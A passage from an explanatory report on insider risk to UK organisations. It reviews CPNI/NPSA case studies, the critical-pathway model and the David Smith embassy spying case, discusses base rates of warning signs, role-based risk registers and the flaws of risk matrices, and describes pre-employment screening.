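| Infiltrators' chance of discovery, compared with other insiders | True share of infiltrators |
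|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| One-half | 11% |
| One-fifth | 24% |
| One-tenth | 38% |
| One-sixteenth | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so 6% is a poor estimate of the share of insiders who are infiltrators. The broader conclusion that infiltrators are a minority is more reliable, because they would have to be about sixteen times harder to catch than other insiders to make up half of the total. That is hard to believe of insiders in general, since many are thieves and fraudsters who also try to hide what they do. It is easier to believe of foreign spies, so an intelligence agency should be much more cautious about the 6% than a supermarket should.

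A low share of infiltrators also doesn't show that checks before hiring are unimportant, because those checks may have turned some infiltrators away.

### What the study cannot show

The study has no comparison group of ordinary employees, so the traits its insiders shared cannot be used to predict who will become one. Many of them had been in their organisations for some years, but so have many honest employees. If 60% of both insiders and all staff had served more than three years (invented figures), length of service would not help an employer identify insiders. NPSA accepts part of this point, warning in the 2014 guide that no single indicator is ever likely to identify an insider reliably and that even a cluster of worrying behaviours may have an innocent explanation.

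The study also contains little about accidents, and CPNI's IT paper from the same year suggests that this is a large gap. CPNI wrote in that paper that outsiders usually broke into computer networks by emailing staff malware attachments, and that the employees who opened them mostly did so inadvertently. An employer that applied the 76% figure to all insider events would greatly overestimate how many people act deliberately.

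The study also cannot show how common insider acts are, because CPNI collected 120 cases rather than surveying organisations. The IT paper partly fills this gap by citing a 2013 survey of information security breaches by the accountancy firm PwC. Among large organisations, 31% had experienced misuse of confidential information and 66% had experienced unauthorised access, both of which CPNI treated as insider-related. Staff had deliberately caused 10% of companies' most serious breaches, although CPNI thought some of those cases were probably not malicious.

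### An American comparison

The main pattern also appears in *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which explains its method in full. The study examined 83 people who had removed material from the US Department of Defense without permission. Most passed or tried to pass it to a foreign recipient. The study included only people who were arrested after 19 November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. It used only public sources. Two researchers separately coded each case on 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

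The researchers found that 9 of the 83, or 11%, had sought a particular job or career intending to remove material. They found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, which is slightly weaker than evidence that there was none. The 11% may also be somewhat too high to compare with CPNI's infiltrators, because the researchers' examples of this behaviour include refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets, which a person could do after joining honestly.

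| | CPNI | Jaros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120, from the UK and overseas | 83, all from US defence |
| Who qualified | People who exploited their access or intended to | People who removed defence material without permission |
| Took the job in order to misuse it | 6% | 11% |
| Range allowing for chance | 3% to 12% | 6% to 19% |
| Acted on their own initiative | 76% were self-initiated | 57% approached a recipient with an offer |

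The two ranges overlap, so the difference between 6% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The figures in the last row are harder to compare because they measure different things. Forty-seven of the Americans volunteered their services to someone who was not allowed to have the material, while 24 responded to an approach, and some did both at different times. A British employee who stole from the payroll would count as self-initiated without offering anything to anyone.

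The motives look similar in both countries. Money was the most common American motive, with 40 people, followed by ideology with 25. Revenge and the hope of a better career came next, with 13 each. People had two motives on average, which fits NPSA's description of mixed motives. Few of the Americans showed signs of financial pressure, and Jaros and colleagues concluded that the financial motive came from greed more often than from debt. NPSA's 2014 guide lists debt among the circumstances that can make an employee vulnerable. The American result is consistent with that, but it suggests that checking for debt would miss many people who want money.

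The American study also gives figures where NPSA gives only general descriptions. Of the 83 people, 32 were active for two years or less and 11 for more than ten. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest, and in 23 of those cases somebody reported it. That is a higher rate of reporting than NPSA's remarks about silent colleagues might suggest, but the true rate was probably lower, because a reported concern is more likely to reach a court record or a newspaper than one that a colleague kept quiet about.

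Insiders often used simple methods to remove material. Of the 45 people whose method was known, 17 carried the material out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and 7 hid it in their clothing. Another 10 sent it by email or fax, and 10 memorised the information. Monitoring computer networks would have caught few of the people who walked out with paper, and probably none of those who relied on memory.

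Like CPNI, Jaros and colleagues had no comparison group. All but 4 of the 83 people they studied were men, but more than half were serving in the armed forces, where most people are men. They concluded that there was no demographic profile apart from sex, and warned that their results might not apply to private companies.

Both studies also depend on people who were caught, so undiscovered cases may differ even where the studies agree. The American sample is narrower still because it excludes anyone whose employer dealt with the matter quietly. It may also overrepresent volunteers. Undercover agents or informants had contact with 28 of the 83, and someone who offers secrets to a stranger is probably easier to catch this way than someone with an experienced foreign handler.

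### Newer British figures

No newer British case study on this scale appears to be public, and the percentages NPSA quotes in its guidance still come from the 2013 study. The cases are all more than a decade old and predate the widespread move to home working. In 2013 CPNI was writing about memory sticks and private webmail. Employees now have many other ways to move files, and managers see some staff in person much less often.

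Recent surveys measure how concerned organisations are about insiders. PwC's *Insider risk* (2026) reports that 60% of the firm's surveyed clients regard insider risk as an important or critical issue for the board, and nearly half expect to spend more on it over the next year. These answers show that organisations are more concerned about insiders than their budgets have so far reflected. But companies can be concerned without knowing whether they have had an insider, and the survey gives no new count of infiltrators or opportunists to compare with CPNI's.

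## How does a trusted employee become a threat, and can it be seen coming?

Most of the insiders in CPNI's study did not plan to misuse their access when they joined. NPSA explains the change with a model called the critical pathway, in which personal weaknesses, stress and poor management build on one another until someone does harm. The model fits many known cases, but an employer who used it to identify future offenders would mostly flag innocent people.

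### The critical pathway

NPSA takes the model from *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), an article in the CIA's journal. Shaw and Sellers reviewed American cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace killing, and found that four kinds of factor tended to accumulate in roughly the same order.

Personal predispositions come first. These are weaknesses that people bring to the job, such as an addiction that affects their judgement, a habit of breaking rules, or ties to people who might want to exploit the employer. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, came from a family with two generations of police corruption, and said this had "really lowered the bar" for him. Shaw and Sellers write that normal, well-adjusted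 people do not commit hostile insider acts. That claim is hard to test, because almost anyone can find something maladjusted about a person after the act.

Stressors then put pressure on those weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. The original model covered personal, professional and financial stress. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw has since added stress that affects a whole organisation, such as a merger, or a whole community, such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

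Concerning behaviours are the signs that colleagues can see, such as arguments, absences, security breaches and unreported foreign travel. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks, had earlier posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility.

In the last stage, a problematic organisational response, the employer ignores the signs or makes matters worse. The Army demoted Manning, planned her discharge and took away her weapon after a violent episode, but left her with access to classified systems. NPSA adds that a bad response gives the employee a new source of stress, which feeds back into the earlier stages.

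Shaw and Sellers also suggested that intelligence officers could use the pathway to recruit agents by looking for people in foreign institutions who show the same weaknesses. A hostile service could presumably use it the same way to recruit a British employer's staff.

### Where people leave it

According to Shaw and Sellers, very few employees ever show all four kinds of factor, and even those who do may never cause harm. NZSIS's own diagram of the pathway includes an exit and four points at which something might lead a person towards it. An employee with a difficult temperament may never meet a crisis that sets it off, or may get through one with help from a line manager or a counsellor. Some people stay disgruntled and work badly without doing anything worse, and others resign.

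Resignation does not always end the threat, since former staff keep their knowledge and sometimes their passwords. Dismissal is riskier still, and Shaw and Sellers cite research in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against computer systems in critical infrastructure. Shaw writes that therapy often reduces risk but in many cases did not prevent an insider act, and he urges security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is safe. The model's developers still consider it an open question which influences take people off the pathway.

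The pathway describes how a person who joined honestly comes to do deliberate harm, so it also leaves out some insiders, such as infiltrators and guards who are fooled by a forged pass.

### Motivation, capability and opportunity

NPSA's fifth principle, on effective interventions, is based on an account of what drives insider events. NPSA says in its online modules that a deliberate event requires capability (the ability to carry out the act), opportunity (access and a reasonable expectation of success) and motivation (a reason to act). These affect one another, because a strongly motivated person may learn a new skill or create an opportunity.

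NZSIS distinguishes conscious motives, such as a belief that a cause justifies a leak, from those that consist of emotion and habit. Pressure can come from inside the organisation, such as a low opinion of senior managers, or from outside it, such as debt or worry about a foreign war. NZSIS warns that insiders may struggle to explain why they acted.

Capability is usually the hardest of the three to reduce, because staff need it to do their jobs. A database administrator has to know how to copy a database. Motivation is private and changeable. Opportunity is a more promising target, because an employer can limit it without knowing who is motivated. A rule that two people must approve every large payment works equally well whether or not a clerk holds a grievance, and it also catches honest mistakes.

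### David Smith at the Berlin embassy

David Smith became a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin in 2016. In 2018 he began to photograph documents in empty offices at night, taking some from desks and others from private drawers. One document was a sensitive report to the prime minister from members of his cabinet. Others contained the names, photographs and personal details of embassy staff. Smith stored some of these in a computer folder whose name suggested holiday pictures. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R -v- David Smith* (Wall, 2023) are the fullest public account of what he did.

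In 2020 Smith filmed the embassy's restricted areas, including nameplates on doors and the views from windows, details that would help a stranger work out where each room was. That May he wrote anonymously to a military attaché at the Russian embassy, enclosing a booklet that listed British staff. He wrote to another attaché in November. The judge was sure that he also had regular contact with someone at the Russian embassy and took payment, though the sums were not life-changing.

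Investigators traced the November letter to Smith, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In August 2021 they set a trap in which a British agent posed as "Dmitry", a Russian with secrets to offer. Smith kept a copy of Dmitry's document and filmed his face on the embassy's CCTV screens. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Embassy employee convicted of spying for the Russian State*, a hidden camera recorded Smith saying he would get the rest the next day. German police arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty to eight offences, and the judge sentenced him to 13 years and 2 months in prison.

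NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* uses the case to illustrate the pathway. The evidence is sorted by stage below.

| Stage | What happened | Who could have seen it | What anyone did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Reported money troubles before he moved to Germany in about 2002 | Perhaps a recruiter | NPSA mentions nothing |
| Stressors | His wife returned to Ukraine; by his own account he was depressed and drank heavily; he worked on site through lockdown | Perhaps colleagues and his supervisor | NPSA mentions no offer of support |
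| Concerning behaviours | He criticised Britain and Germany and seemed to favour Russia; he kept a pro-Putin cartoon in his locker | Colleagues | The judge mentions no report; Smith said that colleagues laughed at the cartoon |
| Insider acts, 2018 to 2020 | He photographed documents, filmed offices and wrote to Russian officials | Probably nobody at the embassy | Investigators traced the second letter |
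| Response, from late 2020 or early 2021 | He came under suspicion | Investigators | They kept him in post, then set the trap |

The judge found that Smith's anti-British and anti-Western feelings directly caused his crimes. He saw "no logical causal link" between depression and a decision to betray one's country, and he had no medical evidence on how serious Smith's condition was. NPSA cites the judge's remarks for its claim that a combination of depression, drinking, isolation during the pandemic, an interest in conspiracy theories and hostility to Britain influenced Smith's decision, but that claim does not appear in the remarks.

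NPSA may still be right that stress played a part, since the judge was deciding how much Smith was to blame, not trying to list everything that influenced him. But the evidence for this comes largely from Smith, who told the court that he had drunk seven pints a day during lockdown and would "fly off the handle at the slightest thing". He also complained of bullying and a "them and us" attitude at the embassy. The judge found that he had lied on oath in the same hearing and rejected his version of events.

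The pandemic is also a weaker explanation than NPSA suggests. NPSA argues that a difficult task requires more motivation, and that Smith's became much easier when fewer people were in the building. That probably helps explain why he did more in 2020, but it can't explain why he started. He had already been collecting documents for two years, and a guard on a night shift had the offices to himself even before the pandemic.

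We learn least from the case about the fourth stage. Neither NPSA nor the judge describes how Smith's managers treated him before he came under suspicion, so we can't tell from their accounts whether a better response would have stopped him. Keeping him in post afterwards gave investigators the chance to gather evidence, but it also left a suspected spy in charge of the building at night. The judge said that he himself had not been told how investigators ran the inquiry, and that this was right.

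Smith's colleagues saw a guard who grumbled about his employer and admired Vladimir Putin. Those opinions are legal, and most people who hold them are not spies. Locking the desks would have made his spying harder regardless of his opinions.

### Two harmful people among 2,000

Suppose that an organisation has 2,000 staff, two of whom will cause serious harm. A warning sign catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. Those numbers are invented, and they are generous to the warning sign. On average, it would sort the staff like this:

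| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will cause serious harm | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Will not | 99.9 | 1,898.1 | 1,998 |
| Total | 101.5 | 1,898.5 | 2,000 |

About 100 people are flagged, and fewer than two of them are real threats. The chance that any one flagged person will cause serious harm is 1.6 divided by 101.5, or about 1 in 63. The sign is still useful, because it raises the chance from 1 in 1,000. But an employer who treated a flag as proof would be wrong more than 98% of the time.

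The threats an employer is looking for are hard to predict because they are rare. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* describes attacks by spies and terrorists as typically the most damaging insider harm and by far the least frequent. For even half of the flags to be correct, a warning sign would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,200 harmless staff.

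Combining signs helps, which is the best argument for NPSA's advice to look for clusters of behaviour. If a second sign were just as accurate as the first and independent of it, about six people would show both, and one or two of them would be real threats. But requiring both signs would catch only 64% of the harmful people instead of 80%. Real signs are also not independent. An employee going through a divorce may well drink more, sleep badly, miss work and quarrel with colleagues, and a checklist would count these as four separate warnings even though they have the same cause.

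### Why the signs look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, affects the research behind the pathway as much as it affects CPNI's study.

Shaw and Sellers cite research on attacks on computer systems in which 80% of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention, for reasons that included lateness, truancy, arguments and security violations. But many honest employees, probably far more than 5%, are also late or argue with someone. If 30% do, treating such behaviour as a warning sign would flag about 600 of the 2,000 staff, and only 1 in 376 of those would be a threat.

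The case of Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba, has been interpreted in opposite ways. She reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienated her colleagues, which Shaw and Sellers list among the warning signs. The model's developers have also used her as an example of an insider who kept quiet and avoided notice.

The fourth stage has a particular weakness here because it counts both inaction and overreaction as problematic responses. Once an insider event has happened, almost anything the employer did will look like one or the other.

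Known cases cannot show that every insider gives warning, because those who give none are the most likely to stay hidden. NZSIS nevertheless writes that insider threats "never emerge without some kind of early warning". In his article for CREST, Paul Martin concludes that the number of known cases in an organisation reflects how well it detects insiders and is a bad measure of the risk. WaterISAC's 2026 summary of NPSA's principles is more careful than NZSIS, basing its claim that signs are visible on reviews of known cases. Shaw and Sellers were more cautious still, writing that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act was "not well established" and that missed cases rarely result only from ignored clues.

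### Tests against ordinary employees

CPNI's study did not compare insiders with other employees, but some researchers have done so, mostly for parts of the model. Shaw reports that levels of anger, blame and victimisation in employees' messages distinguished staff who were merely unhappy from those who had shown signs of insider risk. He also cites controlled research linking personality disorder traits to insider risk, though one of the two studies he names is an unpublished 2014 manuscript that he lists under CPNI's name.

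The closest thing to a test of the whole pathway is a pilot study by the model's developers. The average score was 14.8 for people known to be trustworthy, 27.0 for those referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The groups rank as the model predicts, and the gaps are large. But the averages don't show how much the groups overlap, which determines how many innocent people a score would flag. Scorers may also find more in an offender's file if they know the person offended. The developers called the results preliminary, and they earn money by training people to use the model.

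In a second pilot, researchers scored individuals repeatedly and found that their totals rose as the insider act approached. This is consistent with a pathway, but everyone scored was again someone who went on to act. A stronger study would score a whole workforce and then track who committed an insider act. No such study appears to have been published, and it would be difficult to run because, at two serious cases per 2,000 staff, researchers would need to follow about 50,000 people to observe 50 cases.

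The US Defense Department has considered screening applicants for predispositions, the first stage of the pathway. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts on whether the department should test all its applicants. They thought there was solid evidence linking predispositions to insider attacks. But they found that studies with psychological data were rare and often retrospective, and that much of the research consisted of individual case studies, which do not generalise. They judged large-scale screening premature, partly because of its cost and because applicants would probably misrepresent themselves. All nine experts favoured testing more applicants, though not every applicant. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the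 highest-risk jobs. In the preface, the director of the research centre that published the study called the pathway a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model.

### What a warning sign is for

This calculation matters most when an employer treats a flag as an accusation. Suppose investigators interrogate all 100 flagged employees, and 1 in 100 of the innocent ones becomes bitter enough to cause serious harm. The employer would have created about one new threat while looking for two. The 1 in 100 is a guess, but NZSIS warns that overreacting can push a person further along the pathway, as can doing too little.

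Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and after he was caught he blamed security staff for having treated him rudely and humiliated him. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, and he had already abused his access before that treatment, but the company could easily have been polite to him.

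NPSA holds that a warning sign should lead to help. In its modules, a good outcome is one where a person gets the support they need, or someone deals with a problem before it does damage. According to the 2014 guide, no single indicator will reliably identify an insider, and line managers should listen and resolve problems early. Martin likewise argues that punishment at the first sign of trouble is rarely right, because most people will never become harmful insiders. He dislikes the term "rotten apple" because it attributes the whole risk to the person and ignores their work and home life.

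Talking to each flagged employee is a good way to deal with false alarms. A hundred half-hour conversations take 50 hours of managers' time, which an organisation of 2,000 people can spare. Many of those employees will be ill, in debt or badly managed rather than a threat, and the conversation may help them.

Employers can also use the model less gently. Shaw and Sellers themselves proposed giving people a total risk score to help investigators set priorities, and Shaw now describes software that takes about two hours to score a case and compares the result with "known bad" scores. A shorter version takes 20 minutes. If staff believe that mentioning a divorce will raise their score, they will stop mentioning divorces, and managers will lose the early warning that the approach depends on.

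Support is also the wrong response to some signs. A manager can reasonably start with a friendly talk when a guard seems lonely and angry. But once investigators had identified Smith as the source of a letter to a Russian attaché, such a talk would only have warned him.

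## How does an organisation work out which roles carry the most risk?

NPSA's method rates jobs rather than the people who hold them. An employer lists the assets it most needs to protect, works out which jobs would let someone harm them, and scores each possible event for likelihood and impact. The most useful result is the list of which jobs give access to which assets. The scores are much less reliable, and multiplying likelihood by impact can put the wrong risk first.

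### The Insider Risk Mitigation Framework

NPSA's Insider Risk Mitigation Framework is built on visible support from the board, a group of practitioners and stakeholders from across the business, and a role-based risk assessment. These support six kinds of mitigation: policies and procedures, employment screening and vetting, physical and technical measures, education and training, monitoring and review, and investigation and discipline. Communications, security culture and continuous improvement are "concurrent actions" that run alongside them.

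The assessment comes early so that the employer knows where to spend money. Without it, a company might run credit checks on all 500 staff when only six can make payments. NPSA's *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* (2020) assigns the task to an insider risk working group and says that nothing else can effectively inform the later steps. That is a little overstated, since cancelling leavers' passwords is worth doing whatever the assessment finds.

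Boards also need detail about insider risk, but NPSA has found that many companies' strategic risk registers contain only a single entry for it. An entry that just rates insider risk as "high" doesn't show directors whether the company needs better locks or better audits.

### The ten steps

NPSA sets out the process as a ten-step plan:

1. Identify assets and systems, where they are, and whether a third party manages them.
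2. Categorise them by how critical they are to the business.
3. Identify threats, with information from NPSA, NCSC, the police and similar organisations.
4. Assess the risks: write scenarios, find the roles with the greatest opportunity to bring each one about, and consider likelihood and impact.
5. Record the existing measures in an insider risk register, and whether they are sufficient.
6. Record any additional measures that would be proportionate.
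7. Prioritise those measures, because senior managers may not approve them all.
8. Have an assigned owner put each approved measure into practice.
9. Monitor whether the measures work.
10. Brief everyone the changes affect, including legal, finance and IT staff.

NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* suggests starting by walking through an ordinary working day and noting each pass, login and contact. In the case study, a fictional manufacturer discovers two problems that could become serious even without a malicious employee: only one engineer knows how to maintain its old production line, and nobody has ever tested its server backup.

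Scenarios have to be specific. CPNI's *Personnel Security Risk Assessment* (2013), the forerunner of the current guidance, notes that leaking information to a competitor may need different scores from leaking it to a terrorist group. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, recommends that every risk statement name a consequence, an asset, a source and an event. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean foreign espionage or a briefcase stolen from a car, which need very different remedies.

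Assessors often identify roles that a list of senior or technical staff would miss. In one of CPNI's examples, an employee helps a protester into a research area during a VIP visit. Those with the opportunity to do this include the board's four personal assistants, who plan the visits. In another example, someone disables a fire alarm and sets fire to a server area. The assessors list the security manager, team leaders and server engineers, then realise that nobody in the room knows what the fire wardens can access.

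The group then scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. For likelihood, NPSA asks whether the organisation is a realistic target, whether similar organisations have suffered such an event, how good its security culture and countermeasures are, and whether the workforce has the necessary skill and access. Impact covers injuries, financial loss, damage to reputation and recovery time. The group records the assumptions behind every score, plots the scenarios on a five-by-five "heat grid" and divides the grid by priority. It reviews the register at least once a year, and sooner after a major incident or a change in the threat.

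These scores are relative. CPNI suggested giving the most likely event on the list a 5 and the least likely a 1, then fitting the others in between. An event that scores 5 at one company may therefore be no more likely than one that scores 2 at another. Relative scores also make progress hard to see. If new measures halved the likelihood of every event, the most likely would still score 5, although CPNI expected successful measures to move risks across the grid.

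The written assumptions are more useful than the scores. A later reviewer can check whether "database access is not audited" is still true and, if so, get someone to fix it, but a score of 3 alone gives them little to act on.

### A register for an invented AI developer

A Bristol company with 300 employees trains AI models. Its critical assets include its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its unpublished research and the records of its safety tests. The working group writes four scenarios. Everything in the register is invented.

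| Scenario | Roles with the access | Likelihood and assumption | Impact and assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model weights leaves the company | Infrastructure engineers, some researchers, a cloud contractor | 2: few people have access | 5: the company could not get the copy back or control its use |
| A researcher discloses unpublished results by mistake | All researchers, communications staff | 4: it happened twice last year | 3: competitors would gain a few months |
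| Someone alters safety test results before a launch | Testing team, release managers | 2: a second person reviews the results | 4: customers could receive a faulty model |
| An employee lets in an unauthorised visitor | All staff, cleaners, receptionists | 3: staff rarely challenge strangers | 2: sensitive rooms need a second pass |

The group then records what the company already does about each scenario, what more it could do and who will see to it.

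| Scenario | Existing measure | Additional measure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leave | Access limited by team | Limit access to named people; require a second person's approval for any copy | Head of infrastructure |
| Results disclosed by mistake | Annual training | A quick check by a colleague before drafts go out | Head of research |
| Test results altered | Second reviewer | Keep a separate record that the testing team cannot edit | Head of safety |
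| Visitor let in | Reception desk | Encourage staff to challenge strangers | Office manager |

Before accepting the first row, the group checks the assumption that few people can access the weights. IT staff find that 45 people can, but only 15 need to. Removing access for the other 30 is easy and doesn't require judging anyone's loyalty. Without this check, the company would have kept a low score based on a false assumption.

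### Twelve against ten

Many risk assessments multiply likelihood by impact. In Bristol this ranks the mistaken disclosure first.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results disclosed by mistake | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Weights leave | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Test results altered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Visitor let in | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Talbot adds the two scores in his own example and thinks multiplying them would give functionally the same result. In this case the results differ, because adding produces a tie. NPSA instead recommends putting very high impact risks among the top priorities however unlikely they are, which puts the weights at the top of the company's list.

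CPNI explicitly refused to multiply likelihood by impact, because a rare but severe event could then get the same score, and so the same priority, as a frequent but minor one. It called its approach "impact driven", but let employers choose a different one.

Multiplying likelihood by impact is unreliable because the scores show only an order. Comparing 12 (4 × 3) with 10 (2 × 5) is valid only if a likelihood of 4 is twice a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 is only two-thirds worse than an impact of 3, and nobody in Bristol decided that either was true.

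The government's register of national emergencies also uses a five-by-five grid, but it defines the likelihood scores. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a 2 means a chance of 0.2% to 1% and a 4 means 5% to 25%. Each step is about five times as likely as the one below, so a 4 is about 25 times as likely as a 2.

If the Bristol company's scores followed that scale, losing the weights would have the larger expected cost only if it did more than 25 times as much damage as the mistake. If the mistake costs £200,000 and losing the weights costs £100 million, or 500 times as much, then losing the weights has 20 times the expected cost. If losing the weights costs £2 million instead, the mistake has the larger expected cost. The company could have given impact scores of 5 and 3 in either case.

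The best reason for putting impact first is that an organisation may not recover from some losses, which expected cost alone doesn't capture. A company can survive a dozen embarrassing disclosures, but it may not survive someone taking a copy of its main product, and better security afterwards would not bring that copy back.

The rule can still mislead. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives the example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard rates the second as the higher risk because each spill is bigger, but the first loses more fuel overall, at 52.5 pounds a week. Small insider events can add up in the same way, and CPNI warned employers to take care with frequent, low-impact events.

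NPSA's case study does not follow the impact-first advice very closely. Damage to a new robotic arm scores 4 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and is priority 2. The sale of staff details scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, but is priority 3. No scenario has an impact of 5, so the case study does not show the advice applied to the kind of risk it was written for.

### Should anyone use these grids?

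Krisper lists 24 problems with these grids, usually called risk matrices, and would abandon them. His main objection is to doing arithmetic on ordinal scores, which are numbers that only put things in order. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 makes multiplying them look reasonable, although nobody would multiply the words. A small change of opinion near a category boundary can also move a likelihood from 2 to 1 and halve the product, while two risks that differ enormously can fall in the same box.

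The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a risk matrix can perform worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Insider risks probably fit that pattern, ranging from frequent, mild events such as misdirected emails to rare, severe ones such as espionage. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little uptake of Cox's concerns in public health six years after he published them.

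People also disagree about what to put in the boxes. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a paper on the European Food Safety Authority's methods, cites research in which evaluations varied vastly from person to person. The authority's answer is to define each level, preferably with numbers.

Even a well-made grid can mislead its readers. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people for *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) and found that matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text. When each step stood for a fivefold increase, people understood the grid better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5. The Winton Centre at Cambridge found that coloured cells bias people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to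 show this bias. A manager might therefore pay to move a risk from just inside red to just inside amber when the same money would have bought a larger reduction within the red.

A single dot on a grid also makes a score look more certain than it is. NPSA's *Protective Security Risk Management* tells organisations to understand the uncertainties in their assessments, but the role-based method has no score for confidence. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which explains the national register, gives every score a confidence rating and draws lines from each dot to show the uncertainty. The Bristol group could also show uncertainty by writing "2, but possibly 1 to 4" beside the weights.

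Talbot, a risk consultant who helped build a commercial risk assessment platform, accepts most of the criticism but defends risk matrices. He argues that they are meant only to set rough priorities, and that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list if it needs attention anyway. He also thinks the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. NPSA similarly says that the benefit of its method comes from systematically exploring threats, opportunities and countermeasures with the relevant parts of the business.

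This is a good reason to hold the meeting, but the group could discuss the same scenarios without scoring them. Scores are most useful when they expose a disagreement. If the lawyer gives the loss of the weights a 1 for likelihood and an engineer gives it a 4, the engineer may know something that the others need to hear. CPNI suggested averaging participants' scores to keep the process moving, which would hide that disagreement. Averaging is also arithmetic on ordinal scores, and is no better justified than the multiplication CPNI rejected.

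Krisper would replace the grid with a computer simulation that combines estimated ranges for likelihood and loss. A bank with years of fraud records could do that well. The Bristol company has never lost its weights, so its ranges would be guesses, though their width would make the uncertainty explicit. Most employers would probably do better to keep the grid, define what each score means, and avoid multiplying the scores.

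### Rating jobs instead of people

CPNI told assessors to rate "the role and not the job holder". An employer can check what access a role has, whereas judgements about who might turn out to be disloyal will mostly pick out innocent people. A role's rating also stays useful when one engineer replaces another, and it covers loyal engineers who make mistakes.

CPNI also warned against assuming that lower-paid staff are more likely to steal or that contractors are more likely to leak information. It was concerned about accuracy as much as fairness, because assessors who have already decided that the cleaners are the risk won't look properly at what the directors can access.

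The ten-step plan departs from this principle once, in step 4, where NPSA asks employers to consider whether people with access could be motivated or coerced "through loyalty to family or country". This pressure can be real, but an employer that answered the question by going down a list of names could easily end up rating people by nationality. It would do better to ask which roles a foreign state would most want to exploit.

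Rating roles can miss some risks, and the most common is probably access that builds up over time. Someone joins the Bristol company as an infrastructure engineer, moves into research and later becomes a product manager. Each move brings new permissions, and nobody removes the old ones. After six years she can reach the weights, the unpublished results and the test records, but the register lists her as a product manager with access to none of them. To find this, the company would have to compare the register with the permissions people actually hold, and repeat the comparison whenever someone changes jobs.

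A register that lists roles one at a time can also leave out what two people could do together. In NPSA's case study, creating a false employee record takes both a member of the HR team and a senior colleague to approve it, so it has a likelihood score of only 1, but that score holds only if the two don't collude.

Former staff are even harder to include. NPSA counts them as insiders, but a register built from current jobs has no entry for people who have left.

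## What can a UK employer check before hiring someone?

A UK employer can check an applicant's identity, right to work in the UK and most of what they claim about their past. For most jobs it can't look at old criminal convictions, and it can't turn people down because of their nationality. A company can put staff through the government's deeper checks for security clearance only if their work requires it. Screening is good at exposing lies but much worse at exposing hostile intent, which most of the insiders in CPNI's study didn't have when they joined.

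### Deter, detect, deny

NPSA's *Employment Screening*, a guidance page last updated in November 2025, gives screening three aims: to deter people who mean harm from applying, to detect those who apply anyway, and to deny them the job. The third aim also covers applicants who mean no harm but are unsuitable, such as someone with three recent drink-driving convictions who applies to drive a lorry.

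NPSA wants employers to screen temporary and contract workers as well as permanent staff, and to screen people again when they move to a different job. How deep the checks go should depend on the risk assessment.

In its *Employment Screening Quick Guide* (2023), NPSA warns that hostile states, terrorists and organised criminals embellish CVs and use forged documents to get jobs, but the guide gives no cases or figures.

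### What each check can reveal

Identity comes first because every other check depends on it. If an applicant is using somebody else's name, the clean criminal record and good credit history belong to that other person. NPSA tells employers to be "100% certain" who the applicant is, though no check can achieve that. It recommends training the staff who examine documents, comparing each document with a genuine example, and buying magnifiers and ultraviolet readers. These methods catch poor forgeries but are little help against a real passport that belongs to a lookalike or that a foreign state has issued in a false name.

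Remote hiring makes impersonation easier, because one person can attend the interview and another can do the work. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. The recruit had passed four video interviews and a background check. NPSA's quick guide, parts of which date from the pandemic, lets employers start with scanned documents but tells them to see the originals as soon as possible. For a fully remote job, that probably means asking the person to come in at least once.

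Employers must by law check that a person has the right to work in the UK, and an employer that gets this wrong can face a large fine. The check covers only whether the person may take the job, not their honesty. Employers can check the status of many foreign citizens through a Home Office online service, which is safer than trusting a document, although an impostor could still use another person's status.

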